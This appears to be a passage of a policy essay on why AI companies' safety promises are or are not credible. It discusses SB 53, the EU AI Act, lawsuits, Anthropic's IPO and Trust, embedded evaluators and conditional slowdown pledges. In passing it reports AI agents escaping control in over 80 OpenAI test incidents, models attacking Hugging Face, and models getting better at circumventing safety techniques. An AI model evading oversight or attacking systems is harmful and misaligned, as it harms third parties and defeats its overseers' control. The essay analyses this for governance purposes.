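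### A test for critics and plaintiffs

Precise rules also produce technical breaches. In 2024, Anthropic had to admit that it had finished a round of tests three days late. If its policy had said "regularly" instead of giving an interval, it would have had no breach to admit. Lawyers worry about such breaches because a plaintiff can present a harmless lapse as proof that a company ignores its own safety rules.

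Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those laws. Anthropic writes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it, and that it addresses legal thresholds in other documents. This separation may make it harder to treat a voluntary promise as a legal duty, although Anthropic's stated reason is to keep its policy focused on the most important measures.

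Someone who wants credible promises will answer that this exposure is what makes a promise credible. Hand-tying works because breaking the promise would hurt the company, and a company that keeps its word should have little to fear from a clear test.

That answer is right about deliberate breaches but doesn't fully account for accidental ones. Even a careful company may avoid clear wording if it expects to be sued over a test that is three days late. The legal risk is also greatest for the company that writes most clearly, while a competitor that promised nothing is safe. A grace period would remove much of the problem. A late test would count as a breach only if the company failed to finish it and disclose the delay within, say, 30 days. With that protection, a company would have little basis for citing accidents as a reason to refuse clear wording.

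### A promise the company expects to break

The least flattering reason for vague wording is that the company already expects to break the promise. Vague wording lets it gain some of the trust that a pledge brings and avoid most of the penalty for breaking it.

A sincere company can have the same expectation. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy of this kind will make any leading AI company pause for long on its own. If he is right, a company is more honest if it avoids promising such a pause, because the promise would mislead people. The short pauses of 2026 do not refute him, since OpenAI did not present its two-week training pause as required by its framework.

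But an honest company can say outright that it isn't promising anything. Anthropic does this with its roadmap goals. Google DeepMind does it in part, by labelling the security levels in its tables as recommendations and saying that its own security may commonly exceed them. However, an earlier section of the framework also allows the company to continue with any other security it judges adequate. The tables omit this, so someone who reads only the tables could miss it.

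Plain disclaimers have drawbacks too. Anthropic got bad headlines for openly dropping its pause commitment, whereas a company whose pledge was always vague would have had nothing to drop. If the public punishes candour more than ambiguity, it should expect firms to write vaguer pledges.

### Governments keep their hands free too

Vague promises look less suspicious when compared with how governments behave. Reiter opens his book with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, on which Schelling advised. In it, a computer will automatically destroy humanity if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine is the purest case of tied hands because nobody can call off its response.

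Reiter concludes that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible commitments instead. He disputes scholars who have used hand-tying to explain much of the Cold War, including America's alliance treaties and the small tripwire force it kept in West Berlin. He also examines deliberate risks of accidental war, leaders who pretend to be mad, and computers with the power to start a war.

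If Reiter is right, a company's wish for flexibility is not a sign of unusual bad faith, since well-meaning governments with much at stake have wanted the same thing.

His reason for excusing governments applies less well to AI companies. A government fears being bound because fighting the wrong war could be catastrophic and impossible to undo. A company that pauses unnecessarily loses money and time, but it can start again. Releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, and a binding promise would help prevent that. Companies have a similar excuse only if a pause could give a more reckless competitor a lasting lead.

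Flexible commitments are also more useful for threats than for promises of restraint. An adversary who sees an even chance of nuclear war probably won't attack, so a government can deter it without binding itself completely. But if there is an even chance that a company will hold back a dangerous model, the public still faces half the risk.

### What vague wording reveals

Careful and careless companies both have reasons to be vague, so vague wording is weak evidence of either. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and that 60% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones choose vague wording. A company with a vague policy then has a 40% chance of being careful, only slightly below the original 50%, while a company with a clear policy has an 80% chance. If the remaining careful companies also became vague, a vague policy would leave the chance at about 50%. Clear wording would then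 be a bad sign, because the only companies still using it would be a few careless ones that might not expect anyone to enforce it.

Vague rules also make it hard to compare what companies do. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest training run. That same week, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but neither framework was clear enough for an outsider to show that either company was wrong.

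The danger of a mistaken rule justifies leaving out some of the six elements more than others. It is a good reason not to promise a fixed action such as a halt, but a much weaker reason not to name a judge or report that a model has reached a danger level, because neither stops any work. Some details have to stay secret for security reasons, but the fact that a model has crossed a threshold rarely does. OpenAI published that fact about Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, although its framework promised such disclosures only for major releases. Outsiders therefore have more reason to be suspicious of a company that refuses to promise this kind of disclosure than of one that refuses to promise a pause.

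Changes in wording can reveal more than the wording itself, because they show what a company is no longer willing to say. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), published on July 7, reported that a new third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Zhu separately found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, which gives a better idea of the scale. A company might weaken a rule because the rule was wrong or because it was about to become expensive. The timing alone cannot settle which, because companies tend to discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, which is also when they most want to escape it.

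OpenAI's framework faces both pressures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached them, so the rewrite was foreseen but late. If the new version drops the halt but names an outside judge, that would suggest OpenAI had learned something about rigid rules. If it drops the halt and adds nothing outsiders can check, the simpler explanation would be that the halt had become inconvenient.

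## Penalties from laws, contracts and outside evaluators

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the people who minded most had little power over the company. A law or contract can give someone that power in advance by specifying who may act on a broken promise and what they may do. Even then, the company will keep its promise only if the penalty it expects, given the chance of escaping punishment, is at least as large as its temptation to break the promise (*a* ≥ *g*).

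### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Companies also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

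SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still writes most of them. It can also change them, as long as it publishes any significant change within 30 days and gives its reasons. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore the new law, when it released the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Only the attorney general can seek the fine.

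New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. Under those amendments it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from the $10 million and $30 million that legislators originally approved.

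The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it, and report to the EU's AI Office on each model before selling it in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

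Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. A breach of the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, though it gives the European Commission a reason to investigate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may deter more than a fine because the company loses what it hoped to gain from the release.

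### A maximum fine and the gain from an early release

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a hypothetical company with similar sales could raise them by 5% for six weeks by releasing a model before the safeguards were ready, and half of the extra revenue were profit, it would gain about $190 million.

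| Law | Maximum fine | What it would take to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 190 violations |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 64 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual revenue, or about $2 billion after a year at this pace | One violation, if the chance of the full fine is about 10% or more |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 76,000 violations by one defendant |

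The company in this example earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, so the SB 53 fine will hardly affect its decision. The fine could still matter indirectly, because a court ruling would make it much harder for the company to deny that it had broken its word. Customers and employees who might have accepted an excuse could then be more willing to punish the company.

The Unfair Competition Law, an older consumer-protection law, has the smallest fine per violation but may be the more serious threat in California, because courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a false-advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A penalty of that size would more than outweigh the gain in the example.

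The European fine is the only penalty in the table that could cost a company more than it gains from a single violation. But the Commission bases the maximum fine on the previous year's revenue, which can be much lower than a fast-growing company's current revenue, and may impose far less than the maximum.

### Safety promises as deceptive statements

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, relying partly on the company's own statements about safety. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies.

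OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It lists no claim under SB 53. A deception claim may be easier to bring than one under SB 53, because Bonta has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people, not that the company broke a particular rule in its framework. Vague wording therefore protects a company less against a deception claim than against a charge of breaking a specific pledge, although courts usually excuse boasts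 too general for anyone to rely on.

Besides fines of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Under this remedy, the more a company gains by breaking a promise, the more it has to give up. But if a company gains $190 million and has only an even chance of having to give it up, it can still expect to come out $95 million ahead. Courts therefore need to add fines to make a breach unprofitable.

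Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. This resembles Sawada and colleagues' proposal for signaling rules fixed in advance. But the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI may not have had to report most of the 80 incidents.

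Lawsuits are also slow. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought the case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless Bonta asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. A company that expects to pay in 2029 for a model it releases in 2027 may give the penalty little weight.

Other states have gone further in some respects. Florida sued OpenAI in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. A fine too small to matter to a company may still matter to its chief executive. Vinyas notes that other states want remedies ranging from disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. A court-ordered halt of that kind would be much stricter than any pause rule OpenAI has written for itself.

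Plaintiffs can also use a company's frank warnings about danger against it. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, also under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the companies' leaders at length to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous. The quotations include Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If warnings like these help plaintiffs win, executives will have a reason to stop giving them, and the public will lose a source of information.

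### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. On November 18, it announced that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering was worth about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Anyone who bought those shares can sue if the registration document contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect, without having to show that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If exposing a false statement about safety pushed the share price 5% below the offer price, investors could claim about $4 billion, over 20 times the gain in the earlier example.

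Securities law protects investors from misleading information, but an AI company can break a safety promise that wasn't misleading when it was made. If the company meant what it said, changing its mind later doesn't make the statement false. Investors also need to have lost money, so they have no claim if an early release raises the share price, however much danger the release creates for everyone else.

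The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is a more promising case for investors, because Anthropic's share price jumped that day. If part of the rise was due to the delay and Anthropic secretly carried on with pretraining, the price might fall when the truth came out. Buyers could not sue over the registration document, which had taken effect twelve days before the announcement. They would have to use the general rule against securities fraud and show that the company had misled them knowingly or recklessly. They could plausibly show this if Anthropic had never stopped training, but it would be much harder if the company had decided in January that its safeguards were good enough.

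Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Warnings like these protect the company because investors can't easily complain later that it hid the risk.

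The prospectus was more restrained about what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will take its other proposed steps to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors had a reason to prefer this restrained account, so the prospectus may not be a better guide to Anthropic's intentions than Amodei's essays. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a unilateral six-week delay, which was more than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus.

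### Separate documents for legal duties

A company may put fewer promises in writing if breaking them can lead to a lawsuit. Suppose one company publishes ten safeguards and carries out nine, while another publishes five and carries out all five. Under a law like SB 53, only the first company is in breach, even though it is probably safer.

Anthropic is a useful test because it separates its voluntary policy from the document on its legal duties, which Williams and Freund identify as its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its non-binding safety goals and its recommendations for the whole industry are in the voluntary policy, where failing to achieve them is less likely to break the law. One would expect this from a company worried about making its ambitions enforceable.

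The law may not have made Anthropic more cautious, though. Its staff were already discussing an end to the pause commitment in January 2025, eight months before California passed SB 53. The fine is also too small to worry a company of Anthropic's size. And separating the documents gives only partial protection, since a prosecutor who alleges deception can quote either one.

SB 53 may even have broadened Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the company's voluntary policy no longer mentions radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Anthropic must still address all three in its compliance framework because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers them, although it counts a cyberattack only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

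The evidence that companies promise less when their commitments are enforceable is fairly weak in this case. The risk should be greatest when a law enforces whatever a company writes, and smaller when regulators set a minimum. The EU code sets more of a minimum than SB 53 does, because it specifies in some detail what a framework must contain.

Legal duties also make voluntary promises less informative. Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports was the easiest of its commitments to check. But Williams and Freund think these reports contain broadly the information that companies already have to give California every quarter and that the EU code expects from its signatories. A company indifferent to safety would have to supply most of it too, so outsiders learn less about Anthropic from the fact that it reports.

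### Trustees, founders and contracts

A company can also tie its hands by giving someone else power over its managers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the board could dismiss the chief executive.

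An executive may fear losing the job more than a fine that the company would barely notice. The trustees don't gain from an early release, so they should be less tempted to excuse one. However, their power over directors doesn't oblige them to punish any particular breach. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the Trust's four members as a global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty.

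The trustees also share power with Anthropic's seven co-founders, who jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. The Trust is therefore a weaker constraint on the founders than on a hired chief executive who might replace them.

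Founder control has mixed effects on the temptation to break a promise. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Shareholders therefore can't remove the founders for pausing development, which makes a pause easier to keep up, but they also can't remove them for breaking a promise to pause. The founders still have a lot to gain from a high share price. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but that would leave each of them with about $4 billion.

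Shareholders have another option because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, anyone who owns at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty. That is about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so a safety-minded foundation could easily qualify. But a judge will usually accept any informed decision that a reasonable person could defend, as long as the directors had no personal stake in it. People who own no shares cannot sue under this rule, even if the company's models have harmed them.

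An ordinary contract could be more specific. An AI company could promise a customer that it will not release a model until an auditor approves the safeguards, and agree to pay if it breaks that promise. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for a loss. A customer who wants the model would also struggle to show that getting it early caused any loss, and would probably be willing to waive the condition.

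An insurer would be a better partner, because it loses money if the safeguards fail. It could refuse to pay out, or charge more, if the company ignored the agreed precautions. But Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover harm from the worst risks, and insurers can discipline a company only over losses they can insure.

### Evaluators inside the company

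An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can watch tests and safeguards directly. This makes a breach more likely to come to light, but the evaluator cannot impose any penalty unless the company or a law grants it a veto.

Suppose the company that would gain $190 million from an early release faces a European fine of $2 billion. If there is a 10% chance that regulators will discover a breach and a 50% chance that they will then impose the full fine, the company's expected loss is $100 million, so it would still profit from breaking the promise. If an evaluator raises the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected loss rises to $600 million and the company is better off keeping the promise. With a single SB 53 fine, even certain discovery would cost the company no more than $1 million. Evaluators are therefore most useful when discovery can already trigger a large penalty, whether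 from a regulator or the public.

Outside evaluators also have to be free to report what they find. If the company pays them, can dismiss them and decides what they may publish, it can suppress bad findings. It would help if the company agreed in advance to let evaluators report a breach to a regulator without the company's permission, and to announce and explain any decision to end their access.

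Anthropic seems to have changed its position on outside scrutiny during 2026. In February, according to Williams and Freund, it argued that broader external review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them. By October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was willing to host evaluators even if its competitors did not.

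That offer could reveal more about a company than most safety promises do. Being watched takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks even for a careful company, but a careless one has much more to lose because it has breaches to hide. Schooling was informative in Spence's example because of the same kind of difference in cost. The offer also suits the promise Amodei made for January, because an evaluator with good access could tell outsiders whether the company had improved its safeguards or lowered its standards.

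## Promises of restraint when rivals may not reciprocate

Anthropic's promise for January will be hardest to keep if its competitors do not slow down. As AI becomes more valuable, a company loses more by waiting, so it takes a larger penalty to make it wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a state promises not to exploit an overwhelming lead in AI.

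### A prize that outgrows the penalty

In their scenario, the United States is about to develop AI that could threaten the survival of its adversaries. An adversary that expects this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore like to promise that it will leave its adversaries alone once it has the power to overwhelm them.

With such power, the United States would lose little by carrying out its threats, which would make those threats easier to believe and its promises of restraint harder to believe.

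Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first, the *power shift* problem, is that a penalty large enough to deter today may look trivial later. Sanctions that cost $500 billion would take about 1.7% of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.17% if AI made the economy ten times larger. The second is that the penalty has to exceed what even a highly aggressive American government would gain, because otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to strike.

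The *type shift* problem is that the government may change. Signaling models usually assume a sender's type is fixed, but elections bring in new leaders, and power can change the aims of those already in office.

Audience costs may shrink just when the promise depends on them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments can normally punish a state in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state may no longer care how they treat it. Patell and Guest think ruling as a hated tyrant would still have some downside, though probably too small to make the promise credible.

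Sunk and installment costs don't make these promises credible either. In Quek's threat game, the resolved sender had more to gain from being believed, but when the promise is one of restraint, the aggressive sender does. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to both a restrained and an aggressive government, but the aggressive one would also gain 500 later by overwhelming its adversaries. The restrained government would accept a cost of up to 50 to be trusted, and the aggressive one up to 550. The aggressive government would therefore match any cost the restrained one accepted, and rivals couldn't tell them apart.

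Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack, so they suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would still have to be enormous, and an aggressive state might take it back by force.

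The promise can be less credible and still work if the adversary doubts that the United States will gain the power to overwhelm it. Suppose the adversary would lose 1,000 if it were overwhelmed and 300 if it attacked first. If it is certain that the United States will gain that power, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance of the power being used is below 30%. If it sees only a 40% chance that the United States will gain the power, it will hold off as long as it thinks the chance of the power then being used is below 75%.

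### What carries over to companies

AI companies have smaller versions of both problems. A fine fixed in dollars deters a company less as its revenue grows, and a new chief executive or a stock-market listing can change how much the company will give up for safety. A careless company may also value a reputation for safety more than a careful one does, because it has more to lose from strict rules.

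But a company has much less power than a dominant state. Courts can fine it, governments can order it to withdraw a model, and it needs staff and customers. Its promise also protects people in its own country, who have more reason to enforce it than American voters would if the promise were made to an adversary.

A third party could hold a company's deposit without worrying that the company would seize it by force. For example, a company could let its cloud provider cut off its access to computing power if an outside evaluator reported a breach. The provider would lose revenue by cutting off access, so the company would need to choose one that would follow through.

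Restraint is also riskier for AI companies than for a dominant state. In the hardest case that Patell and Guest consider, the United States has no close rivals and can hold back without falling behind. An AI company usually has competitors within a few months of it, so it could fall behind if it held back.

### We will if they will

A company can protect itself by making its promise conditional on what competitors do. Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back a model or race to release it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them.

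| | Competitor holds back | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 6 | 0 |
| The company races | 5 | 3 |

If the company has promised to hold back whatever happens and its competitor races, it loses 3 by keeping the promise. A promise to hold back only when the competitor does avoids that loss. Keeping this conditional promise is worth 1 more than breaking it, so the company needs no penalty to keep it. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 5, the company would need a penalty of at least 2.

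A promise to slow down only if competitors do is easier to keep than an unconditional one, but it may reveal less about the company. A careless company that expects its competitors never to slow down can make the same promise, because it doesn't expect to have to slow down itself.

The company also has to find out what its competitor is doing. In the example, holding back is the better choice only if the competitor is more than 75% likely to hold back too. Because training happens in private, a company may struggle to be that confident. If each company waits for proof that the other has slowed down, neither will slow down. A company that wants to race can also dismiss good evidence as inadequate.

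### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with promises that depend on competitors. An appendix to its current policy covers three situations. In the table, "highly capable" models are ones that can automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
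| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match the safeguard, though not necessarily to delay |

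The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless or hard to assess, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case.

The promise to match careful competitors is also easy to escape, because it applies only if *all* of them are careful. One secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence that it has contained the risk, the chance that all four do so is only 41%.

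Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promises still give competitors some influence over it, because competitors who show that they are careful can remove its excuse for being less careful. Anthropic also promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, so it would not always wait for someone else to move first.

### Agreements that someone can enforce

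*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal model that suggests when conditional promises might work. In the model, 100 developers race in pairs for a large prize. Careful developers pay for safety precautions and move at a speed of 1. Careless ones skip the precautions and, in the main example, move at a speed of 1.5, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Over time, developers tend to copy strategies that have earned more.

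The prize is much larger than the other payoffs, so the outcome without agreements depends mainly on speed and risk. Two careless developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it only if they avoid a disaster. If *r* is the chance of a disaster, the careless pair does better when

1.5 × (1 − *r*) > 1,

which means when *r* is below one third. When *r* is above about 78%, developers become careful without any outside pressure. In between, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but the population drifts towards carelessness.

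These figures count only the developers' own gains and losses. An AI disaster could harm many other people, so the public should want caution at a much lower risk than one in three.

Han and colleagues then let each pair agree, before the race, to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both developers accept it, and anyone who breaks it loses speed. In one version, the other developer imposes this penalty and loses some speed too. In another, an outside institution imposes it. Developers who refuse the agreement can be careless without punishment.

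At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful developers offer an agreement, keep it with anyone who accepts, punish those who accept and then cheat, and race against those who refuse. A developer therefore can't take advantage of a careful opponent by refusing the agreement.

The agreements reduced careless development at the levels of risk where caution needs enforcement, particularly when punishment alone was weak. At low risk they left developers free to race, whereas punishing all carelessness held back innovation that was worth the risk to the developers. But when punishing cheats greatly slowed the punisher, some developers who broke their promise to be careful survived.

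The developers in this model can see when someone cheats, and either they or an institution can slow the cheat down. AI companies lack both advantages. Anthropic, for example, can't watch OpenAI's training runs and has no lawful way to slow them. The results therefore support conditional promises that someone can check and enforce, but give little reason to trust promises that companies make on their own.

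### Warnings that look like tactics

Companies may also fail to act together because they distrust each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. Since a lab would benefit if its rival slowed down, the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

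Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a lab always warns about those. If it never warns about a safe model, its rival can trust every warning. If it also warns about half of the safe models, only one warning in three is about a dangerous model.

In the paper's model, labs demand too much evidence of danger before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning may not produce joint action. A lab that shares evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can also damage trust in its evidence. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

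### The statements of September 2026

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reports how the others responded in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

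| Leader | What he said | What he committed his company to | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm that they have | Embedded evaluators | None for the evaluators; wider limits on pace need other companies and governments |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | None stated |
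| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | No stock-market listing in 2026, because of the safety work still to do | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but the details needed work | Nothing specific | None stated |

Musk and Hassabis could have carried on as before without breaking their word. Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares could cost the company more, but investors were already disappointed with its growth, so he may have had other reasons to wait.

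Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as the US lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A six-month lead would allow a total delay of up to six months. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, so a company that wants to speed up can choose a low estimate.

Critics suspected the companies' motives, as the early-warning paper would suggest. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was an election-season ploy or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to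 list its shares.

A slowdown that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's advantage, so the leading company might favour it even if it didn't care about safety. Sacks's test was good because a leader that slows down alone gives up some of that advantage.

Neither OpenAI's training pause in late September nor Anthropic's six-week delay after the election was conditional on a competitor doing the same, so these decisions are no evidence that the four companies can slow down together.

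### Antitrust law as an obstacle

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, although each can decide on its own to produce less. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers will need evidence beyond the leaders' similar statements.

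Conditional promises are especially risky under antitrust law. "We will slow down if you do" is useful because it invites a competitor to reciprocate, but for the same reason it can look like an offer to collude. Companies might also need to share their training plans to check that everyone had slowed down, which could look like further evidence of collusion.

The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because a company can delay its own model without a waiver but may need one to negotiate a common limit. Amodei's essay describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging".

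In November, the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify what companies may discuss, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

An evaluator embedded in several companies could confirm to each that the others had slowed down, without the companies having to share their plans directly. It would need to check for secret training runs as well as inspect the models it knew about. Patell and Guest think that countries might need to track large amounts of computing power to rule out each other's secret projects. Employee-like access should make this easier inside a company, but only if the company hides nothing from the evaluator.

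### From a joint slowdown to separate duties

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

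Separate duties are less likely to cause antitrust trouble than a joint limit on development, but they don't remove a company's fear of falling behind if it slows down. The accord is also voluntary. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it "morally binding", which suggests that a company would risk only its reputation by breaking it. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

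In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include limits on the pace of AI development. If such a law applied to every American developer, a careful company would not have to rely on its American competitors' promises. Companies obeying the law would also have a good answer to the charge of collusion.

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not let either check whether the other's developers had slowed down.
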